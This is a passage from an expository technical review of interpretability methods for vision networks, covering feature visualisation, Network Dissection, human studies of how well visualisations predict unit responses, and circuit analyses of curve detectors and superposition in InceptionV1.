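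Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each update, so that only patterns that persist despite these changes accumulate. If a unit at a fixed position has the weights (−1, 1, −1, 1), fine stripes that match them give a response of 4, but a shift of one pixel reverses the stripes and gives −4. Over many random shifts, the gains and losses largely cancel. By contrast, the same shift barely affects a broad patch of fur.

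The third constraint describes the image as a sum of waves, its Fourier components, rather than as pixels. Low frequencies dominate natural images, so the program scales the waves to make the values it adjusts similar in size across frequencies for such images. If a wave's strength is s × z, and the program adjusts z, each update changes the strength by η × s² × the gradient with respect to that strength, where η is the step size. With s = 1 for a low frequency and s = 0.1 for a high one, the high frequency grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. Olah and colleagues also remove the correlation between the colours. In principle, none of this changes which image is best, but it can change the image the program produces, because the program stops before reaching the best one and may end at a different local maximum.

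Scaling the waves matters more than using waves to represent the image. Rewriting an image as unscaled waves only rotates the coordinates, so plain gradient ascent changes the pixels exactly as before, apart from a constant factor in the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise, but the algorithm printed in their paper has no scaling, so its random transformations probably suppress most of the noise.

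Olah and colleagues combined these methods in a procedure with 2,560 updates per picture. At each update, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. *SALVE* (2025) still uses this approach, applying a norm penalty, total variation and random transformations to the features of a sparse autoencoder. This second network describes a layer's responses as a combination of a few features from a large set, much as Olshausen and Field's algorithm described patches.

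### How the constraint shapes the picture

A single picture can suggest the wrong interpretation even when it is free of noise. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in GoogLeNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet, whose picture showed eyes and downward curves. This suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then made several pictures together, adding a diversity term that penalises images for activating similar combinations of channels. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated it broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

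Olah and colleagues warn that the diversity term, which pushes pictures to differ from each other, can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) instead produces a separate picture for each type of image that activates a unit, and shows eight types for the class "grocery store". Earlier methods mixed such types into one picture with an implausible combination of colours, parts and scales. In *Diverse feature visualizations* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues also optimized a batch of images to differ from each other, to find the changes that leave a unit's response high.

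Some units respond to unrelated things, such as a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call these units polysemantic, and no single picture can fairly show everything such a unit responds to.

Stronger constraints produce more realistic pictures but make it harder to tell what comes from the unit. The strongest limit the search to images that a second network, trained to generate realistic images, can produce. A picture of a dog may then have a convincing nose because the generator adds noses to dogs, whether or not the unit responds to them. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes recent versions that optimize a text prompt for an image generator, and warns that hand-made constraints may introduce biases of their own.

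Magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), fixes the strength of every wave in the image and changes only the phases, which determine how the waves line up. This rules out an excess of high frequencies, but it does not guarantee a natural image. Olshausen and Field's noise images have the same wave strengths as photographs and look nothing like them. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the neurons that contribute to a prediction, on the ground that it keeps the image within the distribution of natural images, but that claim is too strong.

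There is no agreed measure of a good visualisation, so some researchers test how well people understand the pictures. In the MACO experiments, a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution, was harder for people to interpret than ResNet50 or VGG16. *VITAL* (2025) matches the distribution of the network's internal responses to a picture with the distribution for real images. In two user studies, people found its pictures easier to understand than those of earlier methods, though a picture that is easy to understand may still misrepresent the unit.

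Different visualisation methods show a broadly similar progression from layer to layer. In GoogLeNet, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Zhu and Cangelosi report edges and Gabor-like waves in the early layers of MobileNet, honeycombs, grids and spirals in the middle ones, and fur, eyes and flower-like shapes near the top. These descriptions are based on visual inspection, sometimes of very few units. For example, *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) shows only the first two kernels of each convolutional layer.

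### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, which include scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels. They then treated every unit as if its job were to mark one of these concepts:

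1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are in both the marked region and the labelled region by the number that are in at least one of them. Both numbers are totals over the images.
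5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest score, and count it as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

The score in step 4 is called intersection over union, and the cut-off is low. A marked region and a labelled region of 100 pixels each pass if they share only 8 pixels, which gives a score of 8/192 ≈ 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The best detectors score far above the cut-off. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, reports detectors for buses and aeroplanes with scores above 0.25. Regions of equal size with such a score share more than 40% of their area.

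To check the labels, the researchers used an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, such as kitchens and coasts. People had written a short description of each unit after seeing the patches that activated it most, and other raters decided whether the description was valid. The table shows how many units of each type had a valid description. The last two rows give the share of these units' labels that raters accepted.

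| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
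| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers and objects dominate the last three, which supports the descriptions people made by eye. The automatic labels are least accurate in the first layer, partly because Broden has no category for edges. A unit that detects something outside the vocabulary gets a poor score or a misleading label. For example, people called one fourth-layer unit a window detector, but its automatic label was "chequered". Giving each unit a single label also hides mixtures, such as a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets.

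The kinds of detectors a network learns depend on its training task. Networks trained to add colour to grey images have almost no colour detectors, presumably because their inputs contain no colour. Bau and colleagues found similar numbers of detectors in networks with the same task and architecture but different random starting weights. As in the first layer, it is therefore easier to predict which kinds of detectors will form than which unit will detect what.

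### Rotating a layer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as individual ones, which made it unclear whether single units should be labelled at all. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 responses in AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them that preserve all the information, an operation called rotation.

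With two units, the effect is easy to see. Suppose that A responds to grass and B to dogs. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

r₁ = (A + B)/√2 and r₂ = (B − A)/√2

Now r₁ responds to both grass and dogs, and r₂ responds positively to dogs and negatively to grass. No information is lost, because the next layer can recover A as (r₁ − r₂)/√2.

After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which suggests that the original units are better candidates for labels than random mixtures are. Olah and colleagues agree, but in their experience random mixtures also look interpretable often, though not as often as the original units. In a related test, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above and reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated responses and 51.9% with the original ones. So a network can classify about as well whether or not its units match human concepts.

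### Weak responses, inhibition and use

All these methods support a hypothesis about what activates a unit strongly. Network Dissection discards 99.5% of a unit's responses, and the human descriptions also largely leave out the weaker ones, because people wrote them after seeing the strongest patches. Agreement between the two is therefore little evidence about the unit's weaker responses.

A unit's weaker responses may matter more in total than its strongest ones. If a unit responds with 10 at 0.5% of positions and with 1 at half of them, its strong responses add 0.05 to its average over all positions and its weak ones add 0.5. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from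 those behind the highest. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking lower ranges changed predictions about as much as masking the highest. The lowest responses seemed less informative, because most units shared the same labels there, such as sky or the colour blue.

Pictures of what excites a unit also leave out what suppresses it. If fur adds 3 to a unit's sum and wheels subtract 3, a dog beside a bicycle may produce no response, and a picture of fur does not show this. Running gradient ascent on the negative of the response produces an image that inhibits the unit. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) constructs images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. The feature would wrongly respond to these images if the negative weights were missing.

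The pictures also don't show what later layers do with a filter's response. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a coherent set of top images may not establish that a feature influences the network's output. To test that, researchers have to intervene in the network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) did this by removing units from a scene classifier and measuring the loss of accuracy for each class.

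Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the network's output. In a photograph of a car, the fifth-layer feature map with the strongest response detected the text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

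## Do the pictures show what a filter does on ordinary photographs?

If a picture shows what a unit detects, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. Researchers have tested this with human participants since 2020. In most of these experiments, participants choose between two images, so guessing is correct half the time.

### Choosing between two photographs

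Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested units from many layers of GoogLeNet. In each trial, participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activates the unit very strongly and one very weakly, and tried to pick the strongly activating one. For reference, they had nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that weakly activate it. These were either synthetic pictures, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or other photographs.

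In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. With photographs, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who chose correctly in 72% of trials with synthetic pictures and 91% with photographs. When participants had only one strongly activating reference image, they chose correctly in about 65% of trials with a synthetic picture and 73% with a photograph.

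Experience with CNNs made no significant difference. People did slightly better on units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, but this difference was not significant either. An experiment with ten participants could easily miss a small effect.

Photographs may seem to have an unfair advantage as reference images because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. That justifies the comparison, but it does not show that participants learned what the unit detects. If the photographs show a bird on a branch, for example, a participant can pick the matching one without knowing whether the unit detects the bird or the branch.

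### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can tell which part of a photograph a unit responds to, such as the bird or the branch. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a single colour. One copy had the square where it reduced the unit's response most, and the other had it where it left the response highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the stronger response. Someone who knows that the unit detects birds would pick the copy in which the bird is still visible.

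The experiment covered units from nine layers of GoogLeNet, with 323 crowd workers and more than 12,000 trials. Workers who saw synthetic pictures chose correctly in 67% of trials, and workers with no reference images in 60%. Accuracy was also 66% to 67% for workers who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.

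People can reach 60% without any references because the photographs contain hints. Always choosing the copy whose square hides less of the main object gives 63%, and so does always choosing the one whose square hides the less varied region. With the synthetic pictures, people scored seven points higher than without references, but only four points higher than either simple rule. Synthetic pictures are supposed to be more useful than photographs because they isolate the feature that causes the response, but they gave no measurable advantage over photographs when this was tested.

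Two of the researchers who designed the test took it themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The scores were low partly because of the images. In some trials the two squares changed the unit's response by similar amounts, and accuracy tended to be higher when the amounts differed more. A square of fixed size also cannot neatly cover every feature.

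### More natural pictures

These two experiments tested only one way of making synthetic pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with MACO, Fel and colleagues' method of fixing the strength of every wave. The 174 participants judged which of two images would activate a unit more. Both the type of picture and the network significantly affected how often they were right, so results for Olah and colleagues' method may not apply to every other method.

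In the user study in *VITAL*, 58 participants rated how well a picture matched a given word or photographs that strongly activate the same neuron. They also described pictures in a few words. Unlike the test with covered squares, these tasks don't check whether people can tell which part of a photograph a neuron's activation depends on.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

There was reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand, because with more units there is less need for one unit to respond to several unrelated things, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the choice between two photographs. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89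 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, others on 400 million images from the web. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these passed all quality checks.

With photographs as references, people chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every network. They did no better on networks with more weights or more training data. They did worse on the newer architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, though most of the differences between networks were not significant. Synthetic pictures were again less useful than photographs for every network the researchers tried them on. The synthetic pictures helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, which is expected if sensitivity to fine noise is part of the problem.

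The most important result came when the researchers used less extreme test photographs. Until then, they had used the two most extreme photographs in the whole dataset. For two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on the 400 million images, they replaced these with one photograph that activated the unit more than about 99% of all photographs did and one from the corresponding low end. Accuracy with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

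The researchers found no sign that units do something different at their very highest responses, which would have made this harder test unfair. The distribution of responses had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. The 82% in the first experiment therefore measures how well people recognize a unit's extreme cases, and most units respond far less strongly than that to an ordinary photograph.

### Replacing the participants with a program

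Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units with people would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. Their program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to match human judgement. For each trial, it works as follows:

1. Compute the average similarity of each test photograph to the strongly activating references and to the weakly activating ones.
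2. For each test photograph, subtract the second average from the first.
3. Subtract the result for the weak test photograph from the result for the strong one, giving a difference d.
4. Convert d into a probability of choosing correctly, using a function that gives 50% when d is zero and approaches 100% as d grows.

Suppose the strong photograph has average similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the weak one has 0.3 and 0.4. The results of step 2 are 0.2 and −0.1, so d = 0.3. The probability is

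p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/0.16)) ≈ 0.87

The formula printed in the paper multiplies d by 0.16. Since d cannot exceed 4, p could not exceed 0.66, yet the researchers report scores of 0.99, so they presumably divided d by 0.16 instead. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The score correlates strongly with human accuracy. Across the nine networks, the correlation was 0.80 for individual units, about as high as the noise in the human scores allows. The researchers also used the score to predict new results. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks, then ran the experiment with 236 new participants. People did much better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worst on the low-scoring units.

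Because they didn't have to pay participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Most of the difference between networks came from a minority of units with very low scores. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5), whereas the study of nine networks had found no clear relation for photographs.

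A similar trade-off appears within a single training run. In a ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, the average score rose to about 0.93 during the first pass, mostly because of the later layers. It then fell while accuracy kept rising. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people recognize easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. They found some units that fit this description, but they call the explanation a hypothesis.

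### A shortcut in the task

Participants in a two-choice task can succeed without understanding what activates the unit. If the weakly activating references all show maize, and one of the test photographs also shows maize, they can choose the other one. To measure this effect, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry little information about what it detects. Without this strategy, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants).

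The shortcut can change how networks rank. In the study of nine networks, people scored 83% on this ResNet-50 and 80% on this transformer, but the ResNet score is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer score is about 26 points above its own. The Machine Interpretability Score may have the same bias, because it also compares test images with weakly activating references and its creators calibrated it on human results from this task.

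The bias is less of a problem for the finding that photographs are better guides than synthetic pictures. That comparison uses the same network for both kinds of image, and photographs also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed participants no weakly activating images.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In both, participants see a MACO picture of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heat maps of where it responds in them. They then either click where they expect the feature to respond in a new photograph or describe the feature in their own words.

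Each click's score depends on an estimated heat map of the new photograph. A click on a point of average heat scores 50, and a click on the hottest point scores 100. If the average heat exceeds that of 80% of the pixels, for example, a click on a pixel hotter than 90% of them scores 75. This correction makes it fair to compare features that respond in one small spot with features that respond over a wide area.

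The study compared six vision transformers. Two learned from labelled photographs (ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S). The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks trained on very large collections, either of images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) or of images with text (CLIP and SigLIP). The researchers tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than individual units, because units can be polysemantic. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The first two rows of the table give medians and the third gives averages.

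| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for clicks | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Agreement between descriptions (1 = identical) | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence in descriptions (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the model of similar size trained on labelled data. A feature can also seem clear to people who have misunderstood it. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although its features were the hardest to locate and they agreed least about what those features were.

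Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's interpretability is independent of its performance, because they found no significant correlation between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy or results on two other tests. Six networks are too few to support this conclusion. The correlation between clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, similar to the value across 835 networks, but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance among six.

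They did find a strong correlation (0.91) between clicking scores and how concentrated a network's features are in small regions of the image. In the earlier data on individual units, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's responses were and how well people chose between photographs. The relation may depend on the task, or on whether the study uses autoencoder features or individual units.

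The study does not reveal how much the synthetic pictures helped, because every participant saw them together with photographs and heat maps.

### How a network processes the pictures

The experiments with people cannot explain why synthetic pictures are such limited guides. One possible reason is that a picture that produces a very strong response may be unlike anything the network normally receives. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts brain activity from images. Pictures optimized for a region that responds to faces raised its predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did.

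Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this layer by layer in GoogLeNet. They used its final units, each of which stands for one class, so that there was no doubt about what each unit was supposed to detect. If the picture for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they compared three similarities:

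1. between the activations for two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, which is the most one could expect from a good picture;
2. between the activations for photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane, which serves as the baseline;
3. between the activations for a synthetic picture and a photograph of the same class.

Each similarity is a rank correlation, which measures whether the same units are relatively active in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the third value so that the baseline became 0 and the similarity within a class became 1. If the correlation in some layer is 0.5 between two cats, 0.3 between a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 between a cat and the cat picture, the rescaled value is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

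The real values were close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers. There, the network's response to the cat picture was about as different from its response to cats as from its response to photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

A picture can differ from photographs in the earliest layers without harm, since it may have unusual colours and still show the right parts of a cat. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that the network should process a good picture like a photograph in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described detectors for object parts. They conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

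That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test supports. The correlation gives equal weight to every unit in a layer, including many that hardly affect the score for "cat". A picture full of paws, with no background, could activate the right paw detectors and still activate most other units differently than a photograph does. The test shows that the network responds to the pictures in an unusual way, but not that the features in them are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues describe the test as a necessary condition, so passing it would not prove that a method is trustworthy. They tested only Olah and colleagues' method, and propose that developers of new methods run the same test.

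### What the highest response reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to help, assuming the optimization works perfectly. They treat a unit's response as a function f of the pixel values, with all pixel values and responses between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation gives the reader the images that produce the highest and lowest responses, along with the values of those responses. The reader must then predict f(x) for a new image x.

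A reader who knows only the lowest and highest responses can guess the midpoint and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for a general black box, no way of using the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule the reader applies, some other function has exactly the same visualisation, and the rule's largest error on that function is at least half the range.

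A single-pixel image shows why. Suppose two units each respond with 0 to black and 1 to white, and neither response ever falls as the pixel gets brighter. The first might stay near 0 until the pixel is almost white, while the second rises to nearly 1 as soon as the pixel is slightly brighter than black. Their visualisations are identical, but the first responds to mid-grey with almost 0 and the second with almost 1.

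The table shows which extra knowledge about the function would help. An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant. A piecewise affine function is made of several affine pieces, and a network that replaces negative values with zero is one example.

| What the reader knows about the function | Can the reader reliably predict the response, at least approximately? | Can the reader tell whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
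|---|---|---|
| Nothing (black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize its loss | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
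| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The third row matters most for algorithmic transparency. Even if we know that training has minimized the loss, too many functions remain possible for the pictures to be reliable.

The table's result for affine functions depends on how Geirhos and colleagues chose to limit the image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their lowest response at (0, 0) and their highest at (1, 1), but for the image (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1. The images with the highest and lowest responses reveal only the signs of the weights. If the limit is instead a fixed norm, as in Erhan and colleagues' method, the image with the highest response is proportional to the weights, and the two extreme responses give their scale and the constant term. This is why gradient ascent on a first-layer unit recovers the filter. Changing the limit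 doesn't help with non-linear functions in general, because their responses between the extremes can still vary almost arbitrarily.

The theorems concern guarantees, so a single counterexample in a class of functions is enough for a "no", even if training would hardly ever produce that function. People do predict better than chance with synthetic pictures when the test photographs are extreme. They probably assume that photographs similar to a strongly activating picture will also activate the unit, which the pictures cannot confirm. The collapse in accuracy at the 99th percentile suggests that this assumption quickly becomes unreliable as the photographs become less extreme.

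In 2017, Olah and colleagues warned that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues quote this warning but still consider the method useful for analysing what a network has learned. They recommend using it to explore, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other methods, such as looking at photographs that activate the unit. They also showed that someone who alters a network can make its pictures misleading while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same, so an outside auditor should not rely on the pictures.

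## Can filters be joined into an account of how the network computes?

People can read a first-layer filter because they know its inputs are the red, green and blue channels of the image. Olah (2020) argues in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the weights of later layers can also be read once someone knows what the units at both ends of a connection detect. For instance, if a unit has positive weights from a wheel detector along the bottom of its window, a wheel there raises the unit's response.

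Olah's team at OpenAI applied this idea to InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They looked for circuits, which are groups of connected units whose weights carry out an identifiable computation. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compares a trained network to a compiled program without its source code, where units are the variables and weights are the instructions. He uses feature visualisations mainly to name the variables, and he wants other tests before he trusts a name.

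### Ten units that detect curves

The team's most thorough study concerns ten units in an early layer called mixed3b, or 3b. Each unit responds to curves in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give seven arguments that these units really detect curves:

1. Images optimized to activate a unit show curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate it most also show curves, in the expected orientation.
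3. It responds to artificial drawings of curves near that orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When the researchers rotate a photograph that activates one unit, its response fades and the next unit's response rises.
5. The weights that lead into the unit amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. The later units that use its output detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
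7. Handwritten weights that follow the same method give similar responses.

The first two arguments concern only the strongest responses, a weakness that human tests of the pictures exposed. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore examined the full range of responses of one unit, 3b:379, which is active in only 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's responses, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the unit's orientation. The groups matched different ranges of response well, and strong responses reliably meant curves.

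Strong responses are rare, however, and Cammarata labelled many of the images that activated the unit weakly as having no curve. When the researchers weighted each case by the size of the response, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. They attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, because visualisations of what activated the unit revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it uses feature visualisation to correct labels that were meant to be an independent check.

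Drawings allowed a more controlled test. The best ones raised the unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations. "Detects curves in this orientation" is therefore a good summary of the unit's behaviour, but it isn't precise enough to predict the response to a particular image.

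### From short curves to longer ones

The curve units in 3b get most of their input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the layer before, 3a. The weights from one 3a unit to one 3b unit form a five-by-five grid. When both units detect curves of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, with zero or small negative weights around it. When the 3a unit detects the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The 3b unit thus adds evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one and subtracts evidence for a curve that bends the other way.

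Suppose the arc passes through five positions, and at each one the matching detector has a weight of 0.5 and the opposite detector has a weight of −0.5. If the matching detector responds with 2 at all five positions, the sum is 5. If it responds at only two of them, the sum is 2. An arc that bends the other way activates the opposite detector instead and gives −5, which the non-linear function replaces with zero.

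The subtraction may also remove a flaw in the earlier detectors. Curve units in 3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, as Cammarata and colleagues found, but those in 3b do not. If a 3a unit responds with 1 to its own orientation and 0.3 to the opposite one, subtracting the opposite detector's response gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the right curve and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for the wrong one.

All ten units repeat this arrangement of weights, rotated to match their orientation, which Olah and colleagues call equivariance. Someone who understands one unit therefore understands most of how the other nine work. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, though they describe their evidence for such regularities across networks as anecdotal.

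For a single image, the researchers can also work out which 3a units caused a 3b unit to respond by multiplying each 3a response by its weight. A similar calculation divides the predicted price of a flat exactly between area and rooms, but here the result is approximate because the signal between the two layers passes through a narrower set of channels with its own non-linear function. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they display are the product of the weights on either side of these channels and leave that function out. They also leave a large number of small weights from other units unexplained.

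### Curve detectors with handwritten weights

It is easy to see a pattern in a network's weights and invent an explanation for it, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their explanation of curve detection by trying to build a curve detector from it. *Curve Circuits* (2021) calls the result an "artificial artificial neural network". A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, starting with simple edge filters and then building lines, short curves and full curves. The learned circuit they were imitating has around 50,000 weights.

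The researchers compared the two circuits on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the handwritten units approximately reproduced the learned units' responses. The handwritten units are less tolerant of changes in colour and texture. The experiment is strong evidence that the method is sufficient to detect curves, but it doesn't prove that the learned circuit uses nothing else. The small unexplained weights might affect responses to photographs in ways that tests on drawings wouldn't show.

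Agreement on drawings also doesn't determine how accurately InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the handwritten units replaced its own. That depends on how much the later layers rely on curves, and on whether they also use the learned units' tolerance of colour and texture. Replacing the ten units with good copies could leave accuracy unchanged because the network hardly used them, so a fair test would compare the result with the accuracy of a network that has no curve units.

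### Dog heads and cars

For more complex objects, researchers can't draw test images as easily, but they can still examine the weights. ImageNet's classes include over a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs. Over three layers, one set of units detects heads facing left, a mirrored set detects heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. A later unit adds the two together, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way. Someone who had seen only photographs that activate this unit might have assumed that it detects fur, eyes and snouts in any arrangement.

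Olah's team tested part of this account by removing a unit that detects a right-facing head attached to a neck. The network then misclassified animals that faced right. This confirms that the unit affects the network's classification, and does so for the kind of image the account of the circuit predicts.

A unit in layer mixed4c detects cars. Its largest inputs come from units for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows raise its response in the upper part of its receptive field, and wheels raise it in the lower part, so the weights resemble a description of a car seen from the side. If this reading is right, a car with its wheels above its windows should activate the unit less, which can be tested. The evidence for the car circuit in *Zoom In* consists mostly of such weights and pictures, so it is weaker than the evidence for the curve detectors.

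In the next layer, the car unit's output goes mainly to a number of units that primarily detect dogs, rather than to another car detector. These units then respond to cars as well.

### Why one unit may respond to unrelated things

Such polysemantic units make weights much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can consider separately.

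Their proposed explanation is superposition. Each feature has a direction, which is a pattern of responses across the layer's units. A layer with n units has room for only n features if their directions must all be at right angles to each other, but for many more if the directions may overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together, as may be the case for dogs and cars in photographs.

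Olah reports that in small artificial networks, where researchers choose the features, training packs up to five features into two units if the features are rare enough. For example, five features could have directions spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane whose axes are the two units' responses. A later unit could then measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each response by the matching component of that feature's direction and adding the products.

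| Features in the image | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

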